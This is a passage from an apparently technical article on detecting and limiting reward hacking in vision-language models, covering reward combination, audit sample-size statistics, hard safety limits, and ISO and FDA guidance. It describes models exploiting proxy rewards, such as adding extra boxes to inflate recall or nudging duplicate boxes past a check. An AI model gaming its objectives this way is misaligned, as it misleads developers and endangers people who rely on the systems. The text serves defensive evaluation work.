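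Early stopping also limits movement, but a temporary dip can look like the start of a decline. If Shen and colleagues had stopped at step 200 because the RefCOCOg score had fallen, they would have lost about two points on each test. It is safer to save checkpoints, train past the apparent peak, and go back to the best one. When Chaybouti and colleagues compared two training runs, they picked the checkpoint with the highest average F1 from each, which came at step 550 both times.

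Combining rewards helps when an exploit that raises one reward lowers another. For example, predicting extra boxes can raise recall but lowers precision. *EGM* (2026), which trains VLMs to locate described objects, combines an IoU reward with a reward for successful location, and adds a KL penalty and a bonus for varied outputs. Both rewards compare the same box with the same annotation, so a wrong annotation would make both inaccurate. *Multimodal Reward Hacking* cites a study in which image generators could exploit a reward for beauty and a reward for matching the prompt, and combining rewards only partly solved the problem.

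### Auditing the cases where the reward rose

A developer can learn a lot about a proxy reward from a few hundred human judgements if the cases are chosen well. Images whose reward rose during training are a good place to start, because any new exploit should be among them. Auditors should see the outputs from before and after training in random order, without knowing which is which or what reward each received.

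If a model fails on a share p of cases, the chance of seeing no failures in n randomly chosen cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p after a clean audit, this chance has to be at most 5%, which requires

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

| Failure rate to rule out | Cases needed, with no failures | Time at two minutes per case |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 2 hours |
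| 1% | 299 | 10 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 100 hours |

An audit that finds one failure can still support the 1% bound, but it needs 473 cases, and two failures raise that to 628. If the auditors notice only 80% of failures, they need 373 clean cases instead of 299.

The bound applies only to the group the developer sampled, so an audit of images where the reward rose doesn't cover images where it fell. The cases also have to be independent, so 299 consecutive frames from one drive give far less evidence than 299 frames from different drives.

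Random sampling works poorly for rare dangers. If 2% of chest X-rays show a collapsed lung, a sample of 299 contains about six. A model that reports all six correctly could still miss up to 39% of collapsed lungs, by the same calculation. To bring that bound below 1%, the auditors need 299 X-rays that show a collapsed lung, so they have to search about 15,000. The developer may therefore have to choose a few dangerous errors to audit separately and accept weaker evidence about the rest.

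### Setting limits that an average can't offset

An average can hide dangerous mistakes, as when CheXagent-2 became much worse at reporting pneumonia while its overall F1 rose. Developers can guard against this by setting a hard limit that a model has to meet before anyone compares averages. Suppose a developer requires 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than 1% of pedestrians within 20 metres. A detector with an F1 of 0.86 that misses 2 of 299 such pedestrians is excluded, because its true miss rate could be as high as 2.1%. A detector that misses none of the 299 meets the limit, even though its F1 is only 0.84.

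Such limits can also reject good models. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.5% for nearby pedestrians has only a 22% chance of passing 299 cases without a miss. Testing it on 628 pedestrians and allowing two misses provides the same guarantee and raises this chance to 39%. The developer also needs to limit false alarms, because a detector that reports pedestrians everywhere will miss very few.

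Developers can also build a limit into the reward, for example by setting the reward to zero after any critical error. *Multimodal Reward Hacking* recommends this kind of gate as one way to use visual evidence, and cites PEARL, a method that gates the reward with a checklist about the image. However, if every rollout for an image fails the gate, the rewards are all equal and the model learns nothing from that image. Early in training, this could happen on the difficult images that matter most.

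### What safety standards ask for

Road-vehicle standards mostly concern the finished system. ISO 21448, published in 2022 by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), covers hazards that arise even though nothing in the vehicle is broken. An example would be a detector that misses distant cyclists because its reward didn't count them. The standard directs developers to look for the conditions that trigger such hazards, whatever the training method.

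A newer specification, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024), covers AI in production vehicles. It describes properties that developers can use to argue convincingly that a system poses no unreasonable risk. Its published scope includes errors in a model's output but doesn't mention rewards or training objectives. The scope also states that the document doesn't focus on the details of specific methods such as deep neural networks. The contents list of ISO's 2024 draft has clauses on data, on development measures, and on metrics and thresholds. A developer could reasonably document the choice of reward under the last two. ISO has marked the specification for revision since February 2026.

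Draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), comes closer to covering the training objective. It asks manufacturers to describe their loss functions, their optimisation and regularisation methods, and how they set any thresholds. It also asks for training curves and enough detail for a competent practitioner to build an equivalent model. A reward and its KL penalty would naturally belong in this description, although the draft's examples of training methods don't include reinforcement learning.

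Describing an objective doesn't show that it suits the clinical task, and the draft's section on model development doesn't ask for tests of whether a model can exploit the objective. The draft leaves that to validation of the device. It asks for results in subgroups, because good performance in some can hide poor performance in others. In some cases it also asks for tests of how well clinicians perform with the device. These tests could expose the effects of a flawed reward if the developer includes the right cases.

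The recommendations aren't binding. In July 2026, the FDA still listed the guidance as a draft, and its guidance agenda puts the final version on the lower-priority B-list. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a related guidance that is already final, covers plans for changing an AI device after approval. It could matter to a manufacturer that finds a flaw in the reward and wants to retrain the model.

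### Can the checks become targets too?

One objection is that each new check eventually becomes another proxy. If a developer adds the duplicate rate to the reward, the model may learn to avoid duplicates in a useless way, such as shifting each repeated box until it no longer counts as a duplicate. Even if the check stays out of the reward, the developer will keep changing the training until the model passes it.

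Choosing a checkpoint by a separate measure puts much weaker optimization pressure on that measure than training puts on the reward. Falcon Perception-HD's training used 512 rollouts at each of 600 steps, so the reward scored about 307,000 outputs, and each score could influence the model's weights. A developer who compares 20 checkpoints on a separate measure makes one choice among 20, and the model never receives that measure as a reward.

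Choosing the checkpoint with the best score still biases that score upward. If 20 checkpoints are equally good, but each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of one point, the best-scoring checkpoint will appear about 1.9 points better than it is. Checkpoints from the same run, tested on the same images, have similar errors, so the actual bias is usually smaller. Chaybouti and colleagues selected checkpoints by F1 on the same benchmark they used to compare the two training runs, which probably inflated both scores slightly. Because the inflation affected both runs, it should matter less for the difference between them.

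The usual remedy is a final test on cases the developer has not used to train or choose the model. Under the FDA draft, manufacturers would state which version of a model they tested, partly to ensure that nobody has adjusted it to fit the test data. If the model fails and the developer changes it, the old cases are no longer independent evidence. For collapsed lungs, a new audit of the same size would mean searching another 15,000 X-rays.
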